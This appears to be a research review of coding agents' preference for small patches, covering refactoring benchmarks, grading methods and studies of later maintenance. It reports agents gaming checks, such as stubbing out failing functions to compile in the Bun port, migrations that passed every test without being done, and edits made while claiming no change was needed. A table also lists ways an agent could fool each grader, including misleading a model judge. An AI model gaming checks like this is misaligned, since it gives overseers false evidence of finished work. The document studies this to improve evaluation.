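Zhu and colleagues also tried a reward for correctness alone. Training with it left an average excess of 0.189, compared with 0.050 for their full reward. They don't give the untrained model's excess on the same tests, so we can't tell whether training on correctness increased it.

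The finding may not apply to agents working in repositories. A model that returns a whole function can rewrite it without adding risk to other code. If its first repair looks doubtful, starting again may be the surest way to pass the tests. An agent in a repository usually replaces a few passages in a large file, and a rewrite can break callers elsewhere. Test-based training might therefore encourage rewriting within a function and discourage changes across several files.

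No published study seems to compare a repository agent's patches before and after training on tests alone. Luo and colleagues' survey includes Together AI's DeepSWE agent, which was trained on test results, and its patches changed 70% more lines than the developers'. That is below the survey's median, but the survey has no figure for the model from which DeepSWE started. Suitable pairs of models exist. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on 270 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with gains of 4.0 and 7.8 points in resolve rate from two starting points. Its reward also covers the tests that the agent writes, so it isn't a pure case of test-based training. Researchers could compare patches from pairs like these with little effort, but they would have to count refactorings as well as lines.

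## Can agents restructure code when that is the task, and how can it be graded?

An agent that adds the guard instead of writing the shared function may lack the skill to write it, or may have the skill and not use it. Issue-fixing tasks can't separate these explanations, because nobody asks the agent to refactor. If an agent restructures code well when asked, lack of skill can't be the main reason it seldom does so unasked.

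### Told what to change, or only where

*CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 100 refactorings by developers in 87 popular projects. The refactorings are very large, averaging 92 files and 2,605 lines. Each was made into two tasks. The first gave the agent a detailed description of the refactoring, about 1,900 characters long. The second gave only a focus area of about 38 characters, such as "Refactor routing system", and the agent had to decide for itself what to improve.

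The grading combines tests with static rules. The project's tests check that the code still behaves as before. The rules search the code's syntax for patterns instead of exact text. An additive rule describes a pattern that the developers introduced, and a reductive rule describes one that they removed. The average task has 18 additive rules and 63 reductive ones. The score, called alignment, is:

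alignment = (1 if the tests pass, 0 otherwise) × share of rules satisfied

For the library, one rule might require the readers to call a shared splitting function, and another might forbid them from splitting lines themselves. The guard would pass the tests but score 0, while the shared function would score 1 whatever the agent named it.

GPT-5.2 did best of the five models on both kinds of task. The line counts below leave out documentation, configuration, comments and whitespace:

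| What GPT-5.2 received | Tests passed | Rules satisfied | Alignment | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | 76% | 89.0% | 69.6% | 1,978 |
| Focus area only | 87% | 10.6% | 7.9% | 632 |
| Focus area, and it wrote a plan first | 87% | 16.4% | 15.1% | 1,672 |
| Focus area, and a judge chose among its plans | 81% | 25.5% | 20.6% | 1,539 |
| Developers' own patches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,954 |

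GPT-5.2, at least, was mostly able to restructure code when given a full description. It changed about as many lines as the developers did and satisfied nearly nine-tenths of the rules. When given only a focus area, it changed a third as many lines but passed the tests more often, so broken code does not explain its low score in that setting.

Skill limited the others more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67% of the rules with the full description, but its patches passed the tests on only 43% of tasks. Thillen and colleagues trace many of its failures to search-and-replace commands it ran over whole directories, while GPT-5.2 made separate, targeted edits.

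### Bias, oversight or disagreement?

A score under 8% could mean that the agents preferred small edits, that they failed to notice the problem, or that they noticed a different problem from the one the developers had chosen. The published case studies contain examples of all three. This is what GPT-5.2 did in four projects when it had only the focus area and no planning step:

| Project | Focus area | Developers' change | GPT-5.2's change | Rules satisfied |
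|---|---|---|---|---|
| gqlgen | Modernize type declarations across the codebase | Replaced an old type name everywhere | The same, in 231 files | 100% |
| AWS CLI | Update test mocking dependencies | Changed the imports in 178 test files | Made the old imports work with the new library | 3.1% |
| Mockito | Improve internal organization and naming | Split one package into five and renamed classes | Fixed typos in names and tidied a few details | 0% |
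| Bytebase | Refactor routing system | Standardised the names of routes in the web interface | Removed an outdated routing method | 0% |

The AWS CLI task is the clearest case of minimal-diff bias. The agent identified what needed to change, then wrote a small compatibility layer so it could leave all 178 test files unchanged. When it had to write a plan first, it migrated the imports and satisfied 60.9% of the rules.

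Mockito is harder to classify. A single plan didn't help, but when the model wrote several plans and a judge picked the one closest to the developers' change, the model reorganised all five target packages. So the model could think of the reorganisation, but didn't put it first. In Bytebase, the agent's choice and the developers' choice are both reasonable readings of a three-word request. Many human programmers would have guessed wrong too. Thillen and colleagues didn't have a second group of developers attempt the open tasks, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

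The gqlgen result counts against a general aversion to large changes. The request said "across the codebase", and the agent edited 231 files.

With a plan, GPT-5.2's patches were on average 86% as long as the developers' patches but satisfied only 16% of the rules. Patch size is a rough guide, but patches this long should have scored far better if a preference for small edits were the main problem. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from choosing different things to improve. Consistent with this, only about 15% of the lines GPT-5.2 changed with a plan matched the rules, compared with 48% for the developers and for GPT-5.2 with full instructions.

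### Does planning first help?

Planning nearly doubled GPT-5.2's alignment and made three of the five models' patches two to three times larger. This is further evidence that agents can do more than their first, small patches show. But the average gain in alignment was only 2.2 percentage points. MiniMax M2.7's alignment fell from 7.0% to 3.4%, and Qwen3 Coder's barely changed. Planning also tended to lower the share of patches that passed the tests, by as much as 23 percentage points, although GPT-5.2's pass rate did not fall.

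The judge that chose among five plans had read the full description of the developers' refactoring, so a real project couldn't use it, but its result is useful as an upper limit. Even with that help, GPT-5.2 reached only 20.6%, which again suggests that the agent's plans often didn't include the developers' choice at all.

### Refactorings that stop halfway

SWE-Bench ProMax, the refactoring benchmark by Shi and colleagues, has 170 tasks taken from commits in seven languages. The tasks average 262 lines of source code. Experts rewrote every task description to fully specify the refactoring, so agents don't have to guess what to improve. They also removed tests that were too narrow or too broad. An agent resolves a task if its patch passes all the remaining tests.

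The best result was 41.2%, by GPT-5.2 in OpenHands. The same model resolved only 21.8% in mini-SWE-agent, where it averaged 25 steps per task, compared with 115 in OpenHands. That difference is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst models, and some failures may come from the agent stopping too soon rather than from inability. Newer models would probably score higher.

Shi and colleagues compared how many files the agents' patches and the reference patches touched. The 90th percentile was about 20 files for the reference patches and about 10 for those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The agents often found and edited the central files correctly but failed to update other callers, configuration files and test fixtures. In the library, this would mean writing the shared function, switching the first reader to it and leaving the other two unchanged.

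The agents had a complete description, so these half-finished patches can't be the result of overlooking what the owners wanted. They could still reflect a preference for small changes, or difficulty keeping track of a long job. Difficulty keeping track seems more likely, because failed attempts took more steps than successful ones. Shi and colleagues describe agents that repeatedly edited, failed a test and undid the edit without reaching any new files.

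### Passing every test without doing the work

Tests can be an even poorer guide when the task is to move a whole project to a different technology. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 such migrations, including rewriting a C library in Rust and replacing the web framework Vue with React. The projects range from about 800 to 358,000 lines of source code, and agents had 6 to 30 hours for each.

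A migration should leave the program's behavior unchanged, so it has no fail-to-pass tests. The tests instead come from running the original program and recording its output, which means the original passes all of them. An agent that returns the program unchanged, or copies the old code behind a new interface, gets a perfect score. Adding tests doesn't help, since the old code would pass those too. Hong and colleagues call this problem blindness.

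Their grading has three stages:

1. **Migration audit.** A language model reads the old and new source code and answers specific questions about the project, such as whether the old implementation still does the work. It must cite evidence for every failure. It judges each question three times, the majority decides, and one failed question gives the whole submission a score of 0.
2. **Behavioural tests.** The submission must pass every recorded check, of which there are more than 6,000 per task on average.
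3. **Verifying agents.** Six coding agents have an hour each to find a difference that the tests missed. An agent's objection counts only if it supplies a program that works on the original and fails on the submission.

If s is the number of verifying agents that find nothing, and audit and tests are each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the score is:

score = audit × tests × (0.4 + 0.1s)

Because the formula multiplies the stages, perfect behaviour can't make up for a migration that never happened. Eight models in 26 configurations attempted every task once:

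| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed the audit and some tests | 150 |
| Failed the audit but passed every test | 30 |
| Passed the audit but failed some tests | 252 |
| Passed both, but a verifying agent found a difference | 60 |
| Passed all three stages | 28 |

A quarter of the 118 runs with perfect test results had not completed the migration. A benchmark that used only tests would have counted them as successes.

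Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 47.0 out of 100, and passed all three stages in five of its 20 runs with that configuration. It scored 31.0 at a higher effort setting, so the scores are noisy. Agents did much better at replacing build tools (31.4 on average) than at changing the programming language (5.6).

These low scores are a poor measure of agents' willingness to restructure code. When the instructions demand a complete change, agents usually attempt it, and they fail most often because of small errors in the code's behaviour. Almost two-thirds of the runs passed the audit, and 58% of those passed at least 99% of the tests. Eighteen runs scored 0 because of a single failed check. In one Vue migration, four models each failed only one of 21,769 checks, and it was the same one, on the format of the site's URLs.

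### Can a model's audit be trusted?

Two software-engineering researchers who had not worked on the benchmark judged 156 of the runs without seeing the model's verdicts, and their judgments matched the model's on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model had rejected a migration that the researchers accepted, so its mistakes mostly lowered scores.

The audit can check more than whether the old code is gone. In the migration of cmark, a text-formatting library, from C to Rust, five runs passed every test but failed the audit because their Rust code followed the C code statement by statement and kept its manual memory management. The code therefore lacked the safety that was the reason for moving to Rust, a flaw that no test of behaviour would have shown.

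The verifying agents are a less consistent standard. Two of the six used Claude Opus 5, and each found a difference in more than half of the submissions it examined, while the other four did so in 22 to 26%. Without those two, 46 runs would have passed instead of 28. Stronger verifiers will therefore make the same benchmark harder.

### Large rewrites with people in charge

Developers also completed some very large rewrites with agents in 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and the port took 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Willison (2026) gives the cost as about $165,000 at public prices and reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June.

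The agents wrote the code, but Sumner decided what kind of rewrite it would be. The process had several steps:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the result up as a guide.
2. Agents analysed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and other agents checked the analysis.
3. Sumner tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.
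4. For each change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons why it was wrong.
5. Agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and after that through the failing tests.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point, when asked to get the code to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. That met the literal target with very little work, much as adding a guard does. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed long explanations, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

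Bun also shows that the size of a change is a poor measure of how much it restructures the code. The change added more than a million lines, but Sumner chose to keep the old architecture and wanted the Rust code to look like a mechanical translation of the Zig. The main structural change was dividing the program into about 100 separately compiled parts. The port passed 99.8% of Bun's existing tests, but *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026), a commentary on the project, reports that the programming community then counted 13,365 "unsafe" blocks in the Rust code. In these blocks, the compiler does not enforce all of its memory-safety rules.

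Some unsafe code was unavoidable, because Bun works closely with libraries written in C and C++. But an audit like the one for cmark might well have rejected the port for copying the old design. Sumner planned to make the code safer and more typical of Rust after the first release. Whether a literal translation counts as a failure therefore depends on what the owner wanted at that stage.

GitHub took a more gradual approach when it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with human review, while GitHub kept shipping releases. It produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust, or over 6,000 lines per pull request on average. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited one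 engineer and $120,000 of model use, which leaves out the reviewers.

Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that GitHub couldn't have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. Both projects show that agents can carry out very large changes under close direction. But people decided to do the rewrites, so the projects aren't evidence that an agent would have proposed either one.

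### Asked to refactor, again and again

Agents can also restructure far too much. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked five models to refactor, ten times in a row, code that was already in good shape. The code consisted of 50 short Java programs and 10 larger student projects with high grades. A language model played the developer and could ask only for more refactoring, without saying what to change or why.

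The agents made no changes to the code in 454 of 3,000 turns. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first stopped editing after about three turns on average, while the GPT models usually kept editing until the end or close to it. Before first stopping, the models changed between 8 and 31 times as many lines as the original program had. When the requests continued, Opus often started editing again and then changed nearly seven times as many lines as the original had.

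Most of the improvement in standard measures of code quality came in the first turn. After that, the agents mainly added code and made classes more dependent on each other. They extracted new functions and classes far more often than they merged existing ones. In the student projects, GPT-5.5 averaged 22.6 extractions and 0.1 merges.

These models evidently have no trouble extracting functions when asked to refactor, so inability is a weak explanation for the missing Extract Method refactorings in issue fixes, at least for current models. But extracting functions doesn't necessarily remove duplication. An agent could extract many functions without merging the library's three copies.

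Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited code in the same turn that they said no change was needed. In the student projects, Opus did so in 71.7% of the turns with such a statement. This figure is less reliable than the others because the researchers found the statements with a keyword search, which they tuned by treating a match in any turn with edits as a false alarm. They then counted those same turns as contradictions, so the rate mixes real contradictions with misread phrases.

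The set-up was deliberately demanding, and a human programmer asked ten times for more refactoring might also find something to change. But the behaviour persisted with more specific requests and in large open-source projects. Together with the results on focus areas, this suggests that the wording of a request strongly affects how much agents restructure, and that they are poor at judging how much restructuring the code needs.

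### What each grading method can and can't see

Every method used to grade restructuring has a blind spot that an agent could exploit:

| Method | What it credits | What it misses | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests recorded from the old program | Unchanged behaviour | Whether any restructuring happened | Return the old code |
| Tests written for the new structure | New interfaces that work | Old code behind those interfaces | Wrap the old code in new names |
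| Static rules | New patterns present, old ones gone | Good designs that the rules don't describe | Add one example of each new pattern and disguise the old ones |
| Audit by a model | Satisfactory answers to set questions | Problems outside the questions | Write code or comments that mislead the judge |
| Verifying agents | Behaviour that withstands a search for differences | Poor structure | Return the old code |
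| Quality measures | Lower complexity or less duplication | Whether the design suits the project | Split functions into needless fragments |

Some of these weaknesses already affect results. In CodeTaste, an additive rule needs only one match in the whole project. Given a full description of the Bytebase task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every rule, although it edited 43 files and the developers had edited 51. The rules can also be too strict. A human expert checked a sample of additive rules. Of the 19 that had passed an automatic filter, 5 enforced an arbitrary choice by the developers.

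Combining grading methods makes gaming harder because each method has different weaknesses. An agent that returned the library's old code would pass the recorded tests but break a rule against duplicate line-splitting, while one that deleted the copies would satisfy the rule but fail the tests. Moving all three copies into one file under new names might pass both checks, but an auditor who asked whether the readers share a single routine should catch it.

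In all of these methods, someone has already decided that the code should change, so they can grade how well an agent writes the shared function but not whether the agent should have chosen it over the guard. To test that choice, a benchmark would need to include both issues where the owners wanted the guard and issues where they wanted the shared function, and give the agent enough information to tell them apart.

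## Do successive agent patches make later work harder?

A preference for small patches does no harm if the code is just as easy to work on afterwards. In the library example, the guard is worse than the shared function only if someone later has to fix the same crash in the other two readers, or adds a fourth file format by copying an existing reader. Several studies from 2026 looked for such delayed harm by giving agents a series of tasks on the same code.

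### When agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 programs that they build from scratch and then extend, in 196 steps altogether. At each step the agent gets a new specification and starts a fresh session, so it knows about its earlier work only from the code. The specifications describe what the program must do but not how to organise it. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python files, then has to support JavaScript and C++ in the second step and Go, Rust and Java in the fifth. An agent that tied its first version closely to Python has to rework or copy the Python-specific logic each time it adds languages.

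The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. If CC(f) is the cyclomatic complexity of function f and L(f) is its number of lines, then:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √L(f)

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

verbosity = lines that are duplicated or match a wasteful pattern / all lines

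Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 16 and four 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67. Splitting the large function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less would reduce erosion to 0.

In the library, the guard adds one condition to a short routine, so erosion would hardly change. Verbosity is more relevant because the three copies of the routine count as duplicated lines if they are similar enough. Only the shared function removes that duplication.

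Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Duplication nearly doubled over the course of a problem, while the density of wasteful patterns stayed almost constant. Repeated guards would produce much the same result. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. It handled each of seven command-line options with two nearly identical branches, and the agent never wrote a helper function for them. But the agent had also replaced a working standard parser with those branches, which a preference for small changes can't explain.

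Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python repositories written mainly by people:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The difference in levels is large, and only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average for agents. However, the researchers based some of their rules for wasteful code on patterns they had seen in agents' work, which biases that measure against agents. The growth rates are harder to compare because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a young program, while a human step is the gap between two sampled commits in a project that may be very large.

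None of this shows that the next step became harder. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at only 14.8% of steps, and the average cost of a step more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem. But erosion barely correlated with the pass rate at the next step (−0.018) and only weakly with its cost (0.167). The number of lines in the program correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502). Later steps may cost more mainly because there is more code to read.

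The researchers then tried two prompts that asked for better code. One listed habits to avoid, such as very long functions, needless checks and deep nesting. The other asked the agent to plan, write a simple solution and then refactor it. These are averages over three GPT models, calculated from the published results:

| Prompt | Steps passing all tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
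| Solve the task | 12.2% | 0.55 | 0.37 | $0.96 |
| Avoid bad habits | 9.9% | 0.30 | 0.25 | $1.10 |
| Plan, then refactor | 8.7% | 0.41 | 0.32 | $1.04 |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the start, but the code generally still got worse at about the same rate. The first prompt may have contributed to this, because on later steps it included an instruction to focus only on the new features, which discourages reworking old code. But the code also got worse with the second prompt, which had no such instruction.

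The cleaner programs passed slightly fewer steps, though they should have passed more if erosion were a serious obstacle. The difference was only five to seven steps out of 196 for the average model, and chance could explain it.

### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran each later task in a series twice, starting once from the developers' patches for the earlier tasks and once from the agent's own. Comparing runs of the same task rules out the possibility that later tasks are simply harder. The paper's benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes of three tasks each, taken from the history of 50 Python projects. Five coding systems with two models each produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

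Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own changes. If all tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. On the first task of each episode, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance variation between runs can't explain the gap.

Most of the cost came from earlier work that was already failing its tests:

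| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes them, and new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

Success here means passing both the new tests and the earlier ones. This explains part of the gap in the first row, because the agent would have to repair old failures that nobody had told it about. But even on the new task alone, the agent was 7.6 points less likely to succeed when the code had earlier failures. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the problem was missing work rather than badly organised work.

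Once the inherited code passed its earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points, so any undetected disadvantage over the next task or two is probably small.

One failure in SWE-Maintain does resemble the choice between the guard and the shared function. The first task was to make a scheduling module, parse_crontab, work under Python 3. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the places the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code relied on the module-wide names, so when the agent had to add an unrelated feature, 8 of 10 tests failed on its version. The case somewhat exaggerates the harm, because the developers wrote that later code for a module that already contained the names. Someone extending the agent's version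 would probably have noticed that the names were missing.

In another case, an agent wrote a function that split text into lines and lost the line endings. In the next task, it copied the faulty logic into a second place instead of repairing it. The same agent solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

Newer models have similar trouble with long sequences. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine models on chains of 5 to 15 large tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed the whole chain in 18.5% of its attempts. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of steps that followed a failure. Earlier failures may have caused later ones, but a hard project would also produce several failures in a row. Zeng and colleagues did not run the later steps from correct code, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

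### Can passing code still be harder to build on?

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that inheriting agent-written code made later work harder even when that code passed its tests. Their method, CodeThread, splits a benchmark task into two steps. First, the researchers delete the bodies of some functions and ask an agent to rewrite them. The researchers keep the rewritten code only if it restores the old behaviour without fixing the benchmark issue. An agent then attempts that issue twice, once on the rewritten code and once on the developers' code.

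Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. The average drop was larger for refactoring tasks than for bug fixes (8.2 points against 4.1), but there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and GPT-5 did slightly better on agent-written code.

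To find the cause, Patel and colleagues examined cases where only one of the two runs succeeded. Four standard maintainability metrics for the inherited code, covering complexity and length, did not explain the difference. But when the agent's rewrite changed how the code checked its input or handled errors, the odds that only the run on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high. For example, the agent's version might return an empty value where the developers' function raised an error. However, the whole statistical model explained little of the variation, and a judging model traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to these changes.

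CodeThread's results may differ from SWE-Maintain's because the second task in CodeThread is more closely related to the first. It usually concerns functions the agent has just rewritten, so a subtle difference in behaviour is likely to matter. In SWE-Maintain, over a quarter of the later tasks had no functional connection to the earlier ones. The two studies also used different models.

### Clean code and the cost of a task

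In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) varied the code directly. They used six pairs of repositories that behaved the same but differed in how many problems the code-analysis tool SonarQube found. Agents created three of the pairs by making a clean repository messier, with steps such as duplicating logic and merging functions, and the other three by cleaning up a messy one. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials.

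The agent passed about the same share of hidden tests on clean code (91.3%) as on messy code (92.1%). On clean code, it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and made 34% fewer returns to files it had already edited. These savings are modest and noisy, since input tokens differed by 3.8% even on control tasks in parts of the code that were the same in both versions. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes the tool used to define "clean".

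The effect of cleaner code on token use depended on the task and the kind of restructuring. Tasks that spanned several modules used 10.7% fewer input tokens on clean code, while tasks centred on one very complex function or class used 1.8% more. In one Java project, replacing two huge blocks of branches with short dispatchers and named helpers cut input tokens by 35% on a task in that area, because the agent could search for the right helper. In another project, the clean-up added helpers around the central logic without changing it, and a task there used 8% more input tokens.

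The quality of the surrounding code also seems to affect how many tokens agents use to review a patch. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026), agents reviewed and revised 465 pull requests. Each extra point on CodeHealth, a ten-point quality score sold by one researcher's employer, was associated with 3.5 to 6.1% fewer tokens. The size of the files touched, rather than the size of the pull request, explained this difference. A four-line guard in a huge file may therefore take more tokens to review than its length suggests.

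### How much of this concerns small patches?

None of these experiments compares a small patch with a structural one for the same task. SlopCodeBench measures the code that agents produce, which may be poor for many reasons. In CodeThread, the agent fills in functions whose names and locations are fixed, so it has little chance to choose between a local change and a reorganisation. Trivedi and Schmitt's messy repositories contain dead code and duplicated logic that may not have come from a series of small fixes.

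SWE-Maintain comes closest to answering this question, because it tests the size of the agent's earlier patch as a possible explanation for later failures. When the agent had changed more lines than the developers, the next task was not clearly easier or harder. But there were only 36 cases in which clean inherited code made the agent fail, and the estimate is imprecise. For a typical difference in patch size, the odds of failure could be anywhere from about half to 2.7 times as high. The tasks were also mostly small, with a median reference patch of 17 lines in one file, and the researchers excluded pure refactorings. Because the study looked at only three related changes in a row, it could not detect problems that appear only after ten.

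Researchers could test this directly by using the same paired design with two patches that both pass every test. They could give an agent two versions of the library, one with the guard and one with the shared function, and ask it to make the same later changes to each, such as adding a fourth file format.

### Restructure now or later?

The argument for restructuring code early is that every later change to it benefits. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source projects that adopted the Cursor coding tool, estimates that doubling a project's code complexity cuts later development speed by 64.5%. It measures speed in lines added, though, so a project that reuses shared functions can appear slower because it needs fewer new lines. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) finds that complexity rose after projects adopted agents, even in those that gained little speed, and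 recommends routine refactoring. SWE-Maintain also offers some support. When an agent's earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed, that task succeeded more often and used about 14% fewer tokens.

Nobody knows in advance which functions those will be, and this is the main argument for waiting. If restructuring costs as much as one ordinary task and saves 7.1% of the tokens on each later one, it pays for itself after:

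1 / 0.071 ≈ 14 tasks

With the 10.7% saving on multi-module tasks, the figure is about nine changes, which is more than many pieces of code will ever see. Evidence from human developers also adds little urgency. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with 151 participants, developers found code written with AI assistants neither systematically easier nor harder to extend, although those assistants were less autonomous than current agents.

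Early restructuring is also risky. Agents' refactorings during bug fixes often stop the code from compiling, and agents given only a vague area to improve seldom choose what the developers chose. For a single issue, it is therefore usually sensible to add the guard and make sure all earlier tests pass, unless the owners already know what they will build next.

Waiting only works if someone eventually does the restructuring. A request for a fourth file format gives a developer a good reason to merge the three routines first. An agent that refactors less often than developers do may add a fourth copy instead, and the growing duplication in SlopCodeBench suggests that this happens often. The harm from minimal-diff bias would then come less from any one guard than from the agent making the same choice at every step.
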